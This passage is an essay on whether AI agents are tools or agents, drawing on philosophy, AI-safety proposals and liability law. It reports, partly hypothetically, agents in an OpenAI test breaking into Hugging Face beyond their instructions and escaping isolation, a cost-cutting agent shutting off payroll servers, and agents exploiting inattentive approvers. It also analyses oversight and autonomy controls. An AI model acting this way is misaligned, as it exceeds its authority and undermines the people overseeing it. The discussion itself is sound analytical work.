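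Helping the other agents is a better candidate for a goal that nobody gave them. Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks to get information for the rest. One noted that its task didn't instruct the agents to help each other. An agent that cared only about passing its own test would have had little reason to take these risks, although some of the agents that took them already thought they were unlikely to pass. But training to collaborate may have left the model with a habit of answering requests from other agents, whether or not that helps them. To test this, researchers could give an agent requests that would set back its own task and plainly help nobody. If it refused those but still accepted useful ones, helping the others would look like a goal.

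## Whether obeying instructions makes something a tool

According to step 3 of the objection, anything that only follows instructions is a tool. Suppose an officer orders a soldier to guard a bridge until morning. She stands there all night, lets the right lorries through and does nothing else. She does all of this because somebody instructed her to, but nobody would class her as equipment. Clerks, nurses and bus drivers also spend most of their working day following instructions.

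So following instructions doesn't stop something from being an agent. Anyone who defends step 3 has to find another difference between the soldier and an AI agent. The usual suggestions are that the soldier could have refused and that she has goals of her own.

### Could she have refused?

AI systems also refuse things. At least one of the agents in OpenAI's security test declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. Even if such refusals come from training, so do many refusals by animals and people. Trainers teach a guide dog to stay on the kerb if its blind owner tells it to cross in front of a car. People bred the dog for this work and taught it when to ignore commands, but the dog itself watches the traffic. Armies likewise teach recruits to refuse unlawful orders.

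Perhaps the soldier was free to refuse in a sense in which no machine is. The philosopher Deborah Johnson makes a careful argument of this kind. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes five conditions for an action from traditional moral philosophy:

- The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
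- The internal state causes this outward event and directs it at some result.
- The event has an effect.
- The effect falls on someone it can help or harm.

She thinks computers can meet the last four. For example, a computer's internal workings may cause it to send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. But she thinks computers have no mental states. Even if we described some of their states that way, she thinks they would lack intentions to act, which arise from an agent's freedom. Once people have built and deployed a computer, it behaves from necessity.

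This argument assumes that nothing can be both free and subject to necessity, which compatibilists deny. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't support step 3, because it applies equally to machines that disobey. The agents that broke into Hugging Face against their instructions would have behaved from necessity just as much as agents that followed theirs. If Johnson is right, AI systems aren't moral agents, whether or not they obey.

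An agent probably doesn't need to be able to refuse each thing she does. Suppose a soldier ordered to guard a bridge is so loyal to her unit that, given her character, she could never have left her post. Most people would still say that she guarded the bridge, and might admire her more. An objector could answer that she would have refused a different order, such as one to shoot civilians. That is a good answer, but it depends on her caring about something besides her orders.

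### Ends of her own

The soldier guards the bridge partly to get things she wants, such as her pay, a hot breakfast and a weekend with her daughter. The cost-cutting agent gets no pay or time off. The word "only" in step 3 therefore matters, because the soldier does more than follow instructions, whereas a machine perhaps does nothing else.

This answers the counterexample much better, but it replaces step 3 with a different claim, that whatever has no ends of its own is a tool. Step 1 doesn't establish that AI systems have no ends of their own, because a system can follow an instruction by pursuing a goal, as lawyers routinely do for their clients. *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, which Johnson wrote with T. M. Powers, compares computers with people who act on behalf of clients. The comparison doesn't prove that computers are agents, but it illustrates that agents often serve other people's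 ends.

Much also depends on what "own" means. An end can be a person's own even if it came from somebody else, like the ambition of a woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor. If the ambition is hers because she really pursues it, the cost-cutting agent might have an end of its own too.

### Aristotle's living tool

Aristotle thought something could be both a tool and an agent. In the *Politics* (Book I, chapter 4), he divides tools into lifeless and living ones. For a helmsman, the rudder is a lifeless tool and the lookout is a living one. Aristotle treats the slave as a living tool of the master. He adds that if shuttles could weave by themselves, obeying or anticipating people's wishes, craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves.

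"Tool" describes how one thing serves another, much as "passenger" describes a person's relation to a vehicle. A ship's lookout decides whether a dark shape is a rock or a shadow, and shouts to the helmsman, who uses the lookout's eyes to steer. In Aristotle's sense, the lookout is a tool in relation to the helmsman. When the lookout goes ashore and sends a boy to buy wine, the boy is his tool, and the lookout is no longer anyone's tool. In Johnson's example, a stick becomes a tool when a tribesman picks it up and throws it at an animal, although the wood hasn't changed.

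People can be enslaved without losing their ability to deliberate. A general who is captured and sold into slavery can still plan a campaign, and Wiener's clever Greek slave could outthink his master. Aristotle did think some people were slaves by nature because they couldn't deliberate properly, which would make "slave" a word for a kind of being, but that doctrine was false and did a great deal of harm. Even he accepted that other people, such as prisoners of war, were slaves only by law.

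A better objection is that being a tool is only one of the lookout's roles, whereas people make an AI system purely to be used. A hammer is still a tool when it is lying in a drawer, so for manufactured things "tool" may well name a kind of thing, not just a role. But we can't infer everything a thing does from why people made it. People breed guide dogs to be used, too. The company's agent can be a tool in both senses, made for use and in use, and still pursue a goal, so the move from "tool" in step 3 to "mere machine" in step 4 fails.

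### Agency and the level of description

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask whether a system is an agent without saying how we are describing it. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, say that the answer depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer has chosen to record. At a given level, something is an agent if it is:

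- interactive, so that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state;
- autonomous, so that it can change its state without a stimulus;
- adaptable, so that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

They don't require free will, mental states or responsibility, and they allow that animals and organisations can be moral agents.

Suppose the company's finance manager sees only the cost-cutting agent's messages and actions. It answers her questions, keeps working when nobody has written to it, and changes its approach after a failure, so at her level of description it seems to have all three features. An engineer who records every calculation sees a model with fixed parameters that produces output only when the surrounding program gives it text. Both descriptions are accurate, although at the engineer's level the model neither starts by itself nor changes its rules.

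Critics reply that some levels of abstraction leave out what matters. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* distinguishes the user's view of a machine from the designer's. It argues that, on the designer's view, a machine controlled by a table that nothing can modify is clearly different from a human being and isn't a moral agent. Johnson rejects any level that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it, at least for questions about moral agency.

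The three conditions also don't require a goal, so a program that altered its state and its own rules at random could satisfy all of them. Even if Floridi and Sanders are right, the finance manager can't use their test to find out whether the agent is trying to lower the bill.

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and deny that agency is a property of an individual system. They think people ascribe it to one another, and to machines, in particular social situations. They cite a study in which some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others didn't. They suspect that companies benefit from talk of "agentic" models, because such talk can shift blame from the developer to the product.

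Even so, attributing a goal to an agent can lead to predictions that may be wrong. If the manager thinks the agent aims to lower the bill, she will expect it to look for savings elsewhere when someone protects the payroll servers, but her belief doesn't determine whether it will.

### Goals that come from people

Johnson thinks computers have intentionality, roughly a directedness towards some purpose, because people intentionally create and deploy them, so she doesn't treat them as morally neutral objects like rocks. In her view, when a person acts with a computer, the designer, the computer and the user all contribute to the action. Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, likewise understands AI as an extension of human agency. This description fits well if the cost-cutting agent deletes unused storage, since the company wanted that sort of thing. It fits less well if the agent plans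 to switch off the payroll, because the company would never have chosen to do that.

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, ties agency in AI systems to human goals but still allows these systems a modest kind of agency. She adopts a definition of *minimal agency* that requires a system to be distinguishable from its environment, to do something by itself in that environment, and to do it according to a goal or norm. Her main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggests a helpline. The software works out when and how to intervene, but its designers set the aim of getting people to seek help.

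Popa argues that any goals such a system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve the ones its designers gave it. Survival and reproduction, by contrast, count as goals for animals even if they can't represent them. A hammer's shape makes it fairly obvious how it does its job, but a learning system reaches its results through a long process that people can't fully follow. She therefore finds it useful to credit AI systems with minimal agency to distinguish them from simpler artefacts, though only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, act for goals of their own.

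Popa's view is awkward for the objector because she accepts most of what he says about human instruction and still doesn't conclude that the system is a mere machine. The weak point in her view is the claim that any goals a system sets are sub-goals of human ones. Reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level served the researchers' purpose only while the coin was there. In a similar case Popa discusses, a toy robot learns to run around a flat and injures a child. She says the robot may have acted in line with its intended goal of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account. From this, the designers can learn what to fix. But to predict what the robot will do in a different flat, they also need to know what it has learned to aim at, and their own intentions may be a poor guide to that.

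Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, makes the stronger claim that although machines may choose their actions, their designers predetermine the beliefs and desires behind those choices. This is plausible for a chess program whose programmers wrote down what counts as a good position, but much less so for a trained language model. OpenAI's developers, for example, did not predetermine their model's fondness for goblins.

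### Conditions for acting for a goal

Another approach is to ignore where goals come from and list what a system must be able to do. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, divides agency into five dimensions, so that a system can have a lot of one and little of another:

- *Goal-directedness* means seeking out certain results in many situations and maintaining them when something interferes. A pocket calculator doesn't do this.
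- *Autonomy* means starting to act without a prompt and, at a higher level, relying on what the system has learned more than on what its designers built in.
- *Efficacy* means affecting the world without a person having to carry out the system's suggestions.
- *Planning* means doing things now because they will be useful later, after learning that they are.
- *Intentionality* means acting for reasons. For Dung, it is enough that a system has beliefs and can examine its reasons and accept or reject them.

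Dung holds that only goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent at all, and he deliberately leaves open whether it comes from evolution, human design or something else. On this account, step 3 is about the wrong thing.

The computing agent does fairly well on efficacy, because it can switch off servers itself, and it may do well on planning. It does worse on autonomy, since it waits for a request. Dung says that mere tools, such as televisions, are inactive until somebody deliberately turns them on, and that ChatGPT likewise acts only when prompted. This condition seems less important than his others. A plumber is an agent even if she comes only when customers call, and it would be strange if the company could turn a tool into an agent by setting a timer to start it every morning.

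Dung also discusses a condition from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argues that some reinforcement learning systems act for reasons. These systems represent what their actions will lead to and how valuable each result is, and choose actions on that basis. A system with mere habits has learned just which actions tend to bring reward in which situations. Psychologists use a similar distinction for animals. After a rat has learned to press a lever for sugar, they can make sugar unpleasant to it and see whether it keeps pressing. If the rat stops, it was pressing to get the sugar, but if it continues, it may just have a habit.

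Dung thinks Butlin's condition shows only a stronger form of goal-directedness. Many philosophers want an agent to own its reasons, which may require it to reflect on them, much as Archer and Suhendra want a machine to be able to question its plans. But requiring reflection for every act would be too strict. The soldier who waves through the same milk lorry for the fortieth time probably isn't examining her reasons. It is more sensible to require that she could examine them if something seemed wrong. Under that requirement, a system can be an agent while it obeys instructions.

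### What exactly would the agent be?

These accounts mostly assume there is a definite thing to classify. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt this is true of agents built on language models. They say that before we credit something with goals or plans, we must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings, follow it from one moment to the next, recognise it in a later session and describe it without contradiction.

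They give four reasons why language models make this hard. The model keeps no record of earlier exchanges, the same request can produce different outputs, a small change in wording can produce a large change in behaviour, and the model deals with the world only through text. They argue that memory doesn't solve the problem because stored notes are just more text for the model to read. Two agents may even share one model and some of the same notes, which makes it unclear whether they are two agents or one.

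Later evidence partly supports them. When Liang and colleagues gave Claude models notes from earlier work, some of the models behaved very differently in new tasks. What such a model is aiming at may therefore depend on which notes it has been given.

But acting for a goal may require much less stability than Perrier and Bennett demand. Someone with severe memory loss who looks for a way out of a locked building is pursuing a goal, even if she has forgotten the search by evening. A single run of the cost-cutting agent may also last long enough for it to pursue a lower bill, using the growing text as a record of what it has tried. Perrier and Bennett could reply that a small change to that text might make the agent pursue something else. It would still be an agent, but a fickle one, which is a serious fault in high-stakes work.

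Their argument doesn't support step 3 either. If nothing in the system is stable enough to be an agent, then nothing in it is stable enough to be a dependable tool, which would behave the same way however its user phrased a request.

### Harari's agent and Margaryan's tool

The historian Yuval Harari says AI is an agent and not a tool, while Margaryan, in her essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, says the reverse. They use both words differently, so they may not contradict each other as directly as they appear to.

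In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari uses "agent" to mean something that makes decisions. People decide what to print with a printing press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb, but an AI system can make such decisions itself. His main example is social media, where companies told their algorithms to increase engagement. Harari points out that nobody instructed the algorithms to spread hatred, but they found that hatred, fear and greed kept people watching.

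If he is right about the social media algorithms, they are agents in his sense, even though the companies gave them their goal. He also rejects the film image of rebellious robots and worries more about "AI bureaucrats" that decide who gets a loan or a job. But his sense of "agent" is so broad that it includes a thermostat, which decides when to heat a room, so he is wrong to say that every previous technology was a tool.

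Margaryan's much more demanding definition of an agent includes examining one's own conduct. In her account, a tool serves a person's goals and "should remain firmly under human control". The word "should" makes this partly a recommendation about how people ought to design and govern AI, and somebody could accept it because they feared that AI systems were becoming agents. She also objects to calling AI a collaborator, because she holds that collaboration requires partners of similar status.

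Harari can therefore call a social media algorithm an agent, because it decides which posts to show, while Margaryan can deny that it is one, because it doesn't examine its own conduct. Their main disagreement is about whether people can keep control of AI, which a shared definition wouldn't settle. Harari compares AI to a subordinate who becomes more powerful than the ruler, and doubts that companies could simply shut it down once it was used in every hospital, bank and army. Margaryan thinks people can stay in charge if they insist on it, though she warns them against becoming too dependent on AI.

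The table applies each position to the agent that has to cut the company's computing bill and plans to switch off the payroll servers.

| Position | Is it an agent? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes as the finance manager describes it, no as the engineer does | A different level of description |
| Johnson | Not a moral agent, but part of an action by its designers and the company | Intentions that arise from freedom |
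| Timaite and Castelle | Only if people treat it as one | A different social setting |
| Popa | Minimally, in pursuit of the company's goal | For fuller agency, goals of its own |
| Dung | To some degree, if it keeps seeking savings when circumstances change | No sign of seeking any particular result |
| Perrier and Bennett | Not a normal one | A stable identity across runs and wordings |
| Harari | Yes, because it decides what to switch off | A person making the decisions |
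| Margaryan | No | Forethought, intention and self-examination |

None of these answers depends on whether the company had forbidden the agent to touch the payroll servers.

### Choosing steps and choosing ends

Most of these disagreements depend on the difference between working out how to reach a goal and deciding which goal to pursue. In Harari's social media example, algorithms find their own methods. Margaryan wants people to keep setting the goals. Popa accepts that machines can find their own methods but reserves the setting of goals for humans, so she can call machines agents without calling them independent.

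The distinction between ends and steps is useful but less sharp than it looks. Lowering the bill is an end for the company's agent but a step for the company, which wants to make a profit. Profit may be a step for the owner, who wants to retire. Nearly all employees also work on steps in someone else's plan.

One way to find out whether the agent has made an end its own is to remove the reason for it. Suppose the agent finds a letter showing that a research grant will cover the whole computing bill for the next year, however large. If it asks whether it should still look for savings, it was probably treating a lower bill as a means to what the company wanted. If it keeps switching things off, it may be pursuing a lower bill for its own sake, or it may just be following its instruction literally. To find out which, the company could cancel the instruction. An employee who keeps working on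 a cancelled project at weekends has clearly made it her own, and something similar would be true of an agent that kept looking for savings.

By this standard, even a simple system can have a goal of its own. The CoinRun agent keeps running to the right-hand end of the level when this no longer serves anybody's purpose, and nobody can persuade it to stop. It has a goal that no person gave it, but it is far less of an agent than a soldier who has obeyed orders all her life. An objector who wants to classify AI systems as tools would therefore do better to require that an agent be able to choose its goals.

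### A system told to choose its own goals

Suppose the company gives its agent £5,000 and three months, and tells it to choose any lawful goal and pursue it. The agent decides to restore recordings of extinct birds. It finds a collector who owns some tapes, pays a studio to copy them and starts cleaning up the sound.

The agent is doing what the company told it to, so by step 3 it is a tool. But a tool serves the ends of whoever uses it, and the company has no interest in birds. If choosing the birds counts as following the instruction, then something can follow instructions without being a tool, and step 3 is false. If it doesn't count, then the agent did something nobody told it to do, and step 1 is false.

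The objector might answer that the company used the agent to satisfy its curiosity about what the agent would choose. On Popa's view, restoring the recordings would then be a sub-goal of the company's experiment. But a psychologist who pays a student to spend an afternoon however the student likes is also using the student to satisfy curiosity, and the student still chooses what to do.

A more serious worry is that the agent might not have chosen a goal in any interesting sense. A language model that has to name a goal will produce a sentence naming one, just as a program that has to print a random number may print 37. The company could check this by giving the same instruction a hundred times in slightly different words. If the agent picked bird recordings once, chess problems the next time and soup recipes after that, with no pattern, its choice would mean very little.

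If the agent usually came back to the birds, the company could make the goal harder to reach, for instance by having the collector withdraw the tapes, and see whether the agent looked for others. It could then cancel the project and put the agent back to work on the computing bill, letting it keep notes on everything it had done. Some months later, the company could again give the agent money and time for a goal of its choice, without mentioning birds. Someone who had to stop writing a novel when her leave ended might well return to it on her next holiday. If the agent repeatedly returned to the recordings rather than to the other projects in its notes, that would be good evidence that it had an end of its own, even though it had obeyed every instruction the company gave it.

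## What the classification changes for safety and legal responsibility

People who call an AI agent only a tool usually reason that, because it has no plans of its own, it is dangerous only when somebody misuses it, and whoever used it is responsible for the damage. But an agent can be dangerous even when nobody misuses it. They are mostly right about responsibility, although the law can hold the user responsible without settling what the system is.

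### Whether a tool can be dangerous by itself

In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and found the error. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this near miss to warn against giving up human control.

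The warning computers of 1980 were tools by almost any definition. They had no goals and nobody misused them, but they were still dangerous because people relied on them and they went wrong. The claim that a tool has "no danger of its own" is true if it means only that the tool bears no ill will, but false if it means that a tool does harm only when a person intends harm.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, because nobody has shown that these systems have the beliefs and desires philosophers usually use to explain actions. They still conclude that the risks to people increase as they hand over more control. Their case for caution doesn't depend on the system having a goal or a will, so somebody who is sure that AI agents are mere machines has no reason to reject it.

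A goal does change what people have to guard against. Repairing a faulty alarm ends the danger, but a system that is pursuing a result may try another route when one is blocked. Suppose a company stops its cost-cutting agent from touching the payroll servers. That may be enough if the agent merely tended to switch off idle machines, but if it is pursuing a lower bill, the company should also consider what else it might cut.

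### Karnofsky's tool AI

Some people have proposed building AI systems that are tools in a stricter sense. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, which studied the dangers of AI, for neglecting this possibility. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he can but only displays a route and leaves him to decide whether to drive it.

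Karnofsky described an *agent AI* as one that calculates which action would most increase some quantity and then takes that action. A *tool AI* makes the same calculation but reports the best action to a person, along with its likely results and some alternatives, and the person decides what to do.

An agent that works alone all night can still be a tool in the ordinary sense, but not in Karnofsky's, because it carries out its own plans. An objector who calls the cost-cutting agent a tool therefore can't claim that it has the safety Karnofsky hoped for. A tool AI would have reported that switching off a group of servers would save 8 per cent, and somebody might have remembered, before switching them off, that those servers are needed on the last day of the month.

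The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing largely from what users want. Requiring a person to approve every action slows the system down, so a business that lets its system act without approval will tend to beat one that doesn't. In share trading, for example, a program that waits for somebody to read its advice will lose to one that buys immediately. Gwern also argued that agents become more capable, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which experiments to try learns faster than one that receives whatever people give it.

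The use of coding agents since then supports the point about users, because experienced users often let agents take every action without approval. Still, the pressure Gwern predicts can be resisted. A hospital could save its doctors a lot of time by letting software prescribe drugs unsupervised, but a law or an insurer can easily make that unprofitable.

A more awkward problem for Karnofsky is that a person who acts on advice provides little protection if she can't judge it. Suppose an AI system proposes 400 changes a day and a manager spends one minute on each. That takes her six hours and forty minutes, yet a minute is hardly long enough to find out who uses a server. She still takes the actions, as Karnofsky wanted, but the system makes most of the decisions.

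Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues would rather build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and answer questions without trying to bring anything about. One part would form theories from data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities to show how uncertain the answers are. People could use it for research or as a check on AI agents. As a check, it would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high.

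This is a more ambitious idea than Karnofsky's, because a system can leave all the acting to people and still have a goal. A car salesman, for example, only gives advice, but he wants you to buy a car. Building a system without goals is also hard. The CoinRun agent learned to pursue the right-hand end of the level although nobody gave it that goal, so developers have to find out whether training has produced a goal they didn't intend. Even if they do build a system without goals, a customer could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some result and have another program carry out the answers. The two programs together would then behave like an agent.

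### Autonomy as a design decision

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, offers a less drastic approach. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and argue that developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities. For example, developers can have a very capable agent stop and ask before each action, or let a crude one run for months without supervision.

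They distinguish five levels by the user's role. To show that capability doesn't determine the level, they imagine the same model with the same tools and request at all five. The table shows the cost-cutting agent at each level, working for a manager who wants a lower bill.

| The manager's role | What the agent does | Who decides about the payroll servers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when she asks, while she plans the work | The manager |
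| Collaborator | Shares the work, under a plan that she can edit or take over | Whichever of them has that part of the plan |
| Consultant | Leads the work, but asks for her views and preferences | The agent, after hearing what she thinks |
| Approver | Works alone, but asks her about obstacles and important steps | The manager, if the agent recognises that the step is important |
| Observer | Works alone to the end, while she can only watch or shut it down | The agent |

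Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs constantly with nobody watching. Another agent may have access to dozens of programs but little autonomy, because it consults its user at every turn.

They also see that approval may reduce the risk very little. If one agent can make money by itself and another needs only a click of approval from its user, the risks are similar, but a safety test that measures whether an agent succeeds alone would rate the second as safer. Users may also stop reading what they approve, and an agent that works against its user's interests could exploit this by gradually getting a bored user to approve riskier steps.

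Feng and colleagues therefore propose a test in which a person or another AI system stands by to help. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it fails, the helper offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. An outside body could issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew it if the agent got new tools or moved to a new environment.

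The Hugging Face break-in exposes a weakness in this plan. Developers can decide how much autonomy an agent should have, but the agent may end up with more, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around their isolation. A certificate would have to cover what an agent does when it finds a way around its limits, as well as how often it consults a cooperative user.

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, use a different scale, based on how much the model determines what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model decides which of two paths the program takes, then which function it runs, then whether it continues. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code. They call a system *fully autonomous* if it can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance,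 and they think nobody should build one.

Their reason is that the developer controls which code is available at every level except the highest. A developer who limits an agent to five functions can leave out any that would send data to strangers, but this protection is lost if the agent can write a sixth. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some people want full autonomy because it might help scientists understand intelligence or make up for human error, but they answer that people should always keep some control, however capable the system becomes.

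It is hard to say which agents count as fully autonomous. The agents that translated Bun wrote and ran enormous amounts of new code, and the result was useful, but Jarred Sumner could still stop them, change their instructions and reject their work. If agents like these count, Mitchell and colleagues are too quick to say that full autonomy has no clear benefit. If Sumner's control means that they don't count, then writing code isn't the main test of full autonomy. The proposal seems best as a rule against systems that people can't stop or confine, and it would be a good rule whether or not those systems had goals.

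### Obedience as a safety plan

The objector treats obedience as a fact about machines, but Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works at OpenAI, treats it as a goal for developers. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he argues that people should want AI systems that faithfully carry out human instructions rather than act on their own idea of what is good for humanity.

There are good arguments for making AI systems obedient. A system with its own mistaken idea of the good has a reason to resist correction, while an obedient system with bad instructions will at least accept better ones. Obedience also leaves political choices with people, who have courts and elections for dealing with their disagreements about what is good. And an obedient system doesn't have to take instructions literally. A faithful assistant told to "cut the bill by 20 per cent" wouldn't do it by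 stopping everybody's wages.

The main objection is that an obedient system passes on the faults and aims of whoever instructs it. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who tells an AI agent to write 100,000 social media posts falsely claiming that a politician is paid by a foreign power. The agent has to make the posts look like the work of many people and spread them over two weeks. A perfectly obedient agent would do it well. In the past, such a campaign needed hundreds of helpers, and some might have refused or gone to a newspaper.

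Kolt (2025) similarly argues in *Governing AI Agents* that making an agent reliably pursue one person's goals, without further limits, "might embolden malicious actors". It can also hurt outsiders when nobody means any harm. An agent that runs an online shop might charge some customers unfair prices or buy goods that do serious environmental damage, because its owner asked only for profit.

Barak's side can reply that the developer can give the system standing instructions to obey the law and refuse certain requests, and that these can take priority over anything the user types. The system would then be obeying the developer when it refused to write the false posts. This answers the problem of the malicious user, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the standing instructions. If a government or a company's owner wanted to misuse thousands of obedient systems, there would be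 no one above them to forbid it. Armies teach soldiers to refuse unlawful orders partly because the person giving the order may be breaking the law.

It is therefore reasonable to want obedience most of the time and some firm refusals that no single person can switch off. Finding the right balance is hard, and calling the system a tool neither helps with that nor makes the system obedient. OpenAI's agents went beyond the one flaw they were told to use, and Barak's argument would be unnecessary if machines could only do what people told them.

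### What the law means by acting on its own

Recent laws often mention autonomy, but they use the idea for different purposes.

The European Union's AI Act uses autonomy to decide which software the law covers. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one designed "to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's preamble, explains that autonomy means some independence from human involvement, which is the mildest of the three senses, acting unsupervised. The same recital excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

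The Act would therefore not cover the delivery firm's program that sorts addresses by postcode, since people wrote every rule, but it would cover a model that learned to plan routes from past deliveries. A program that searches for the shortest route is harder to classify, because people wrote the search but not the route. European lawmakers thus reject the claim that people specify everything a computer does. They also acknowledge in Recital 12 that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which fairly describes an agent that runs past the coin.

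None of this makes the system responsible for anything. The Act puts its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. Its description of how these systems work includes much that the objector denies, but it places responsibility roughly where he would want it.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A court can therefore reject this defence without hearing experts on whether the system was autonomous.

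The law prevents a company from arguing that the agent did it by itself, but it doesn't make anyone liable automatically. The person suing still has to prove negligence or some other ground, and defendants can still present evidence that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly to blame. Good lawyers will presumably replace the barred argument with the claim that nobody could have expected the agent to do it. Whether that works will depend on what people already know about such agents. After the reports on Hugging Face, it will be harder for a developer to claim that it never imagined an agent breaking out of a test.

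The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. A person who has suffered harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but needn't show that the manufacturer was careless. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes.

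So in Europe a manufacturer isn't excused by its system's surprising behaviour, and may be worse off because of it. But the directive covers only some kinds of harm. A woman whose AI agent wiped her private photographs could have a claim, because the directive covers the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. Employees whose wages arrived late because an agent had switched off the payroll servers would have to rely on other laws, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because only human beings can claim.

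One early case shows how a company might try to blame its software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discount on a ticket to travel after a death in his family, and the airline refused to pay. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline told a tribunal in British Columbia that it couldn't be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the idea, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars.

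The sum was small, and decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts. But the case shows how little the classification mattered. A company is normally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work, so Air Canada's argument would have been just as bad if the chatbot had been a person at a ticket desk. The tribunal also didn't need to know whether the chatbot used a language model or a list of stock replies.

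### Kolt's actors and Desai and Riedl's software

Law professors disagree about whether to think of AI agents as something like human agents. In American law, an agent is somebody who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the *principal*, and under that person's control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law from 2006, excludes computer programs, which it describes as being, "at present", "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

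In the published version of his article, Kolt (2026) calls AI agents "not mere tools, but actors". His examples of tools are systems that write a student's essay or make a company's advertisements. A person chooses the system, gives it a narrow task and stays mostly in control, but an AI agent can plan and carry out a long task with little human involvement. His claim is about what these agents can do, and he explicitly sets aside the philosophical debate about agency and whether AI systems should be legal persons.

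Kolt finds the comparison with human agents useful because the problems are similar. Either kind of agent may know things its principal doesn't, interpret its instructions too freely, serve somebody else's interests or pass the work to others. But the usual remedies may not work. Bonuses, threats of dismissal and court fines have no obvious effect on an AI agent, and people can't monitor it in the usual way when it works faster than they can read.

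Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to equate software with a human agent, but they use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. One of their examples shows how the law treats instructions that leave the agent a choice. A woman hands her assistant an urgent document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, although two other services would have cost $100 and $75. She never authorised FedEx, but he probably had *implied authority* to use it, because a reasonable assistant would have believed that she would agree.

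The same test works for the payroll servers. A reasonable employee wouldn't believe that a company would agree to stop paying its staff to lower a bill. A court could judge the agent's action by what a reasonable person would have believed, without deciding whether the agent believed anything. The test is also closer to what people care about than the argument over whether the company "instructed" the shutdown.

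Applying agency law directly could have perverse results, however, because a principal isn't always liable for an agent who exceeds her authority. If a court treated OpenAI's agents like human ones, OpenAI might argue that the break-in was outside their authority because it had told them to use only one flaw. That instruction is also the best support for calling the agents "rogue", and critics of the word fear this kind of defence. The defence might well fail, since employers are often liable for things their employees do at work against orders. But Kolt quotes a warning by the legal scholar Matthew Oliver that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. An agent would look more independent if its operator supervised it less.

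Desai and Riedl worry more about treating AI systems as legal persons, which could let companies use them as liability shields. If a trading agent were a legal person with no assets, its victims could win in court and collect nothing, while the company kept the profits from its trades.

Kolt also wants people to remain liable and suggests dividing the liability among the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the user. Courts or lawmakers would ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the payroll case, the developer may have known from its safety tests that the agent took drastic steps to reach a target. The company knew which servers ran the payroll and could have denied the agent access to them. Each could have prevented the shutdown in a different way, so it makes sense for them to share the cost.

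Another rule in the *Restatement* that Kolt finds useful makes a principal liable for harm caused by carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or controlling an agent. This rule covers people who build and run AI agents quite naturally. It doesn't settle how to treat harm that nobody could foresee, and Kolt doubts that the usual limit to foreseeable harm suits systems this hard to predict. Holding specialised agents to a higher standard than general ones could also backfire. Large companies might avoid building medical agents, for example, and leave the work to firms that would do it less safely.

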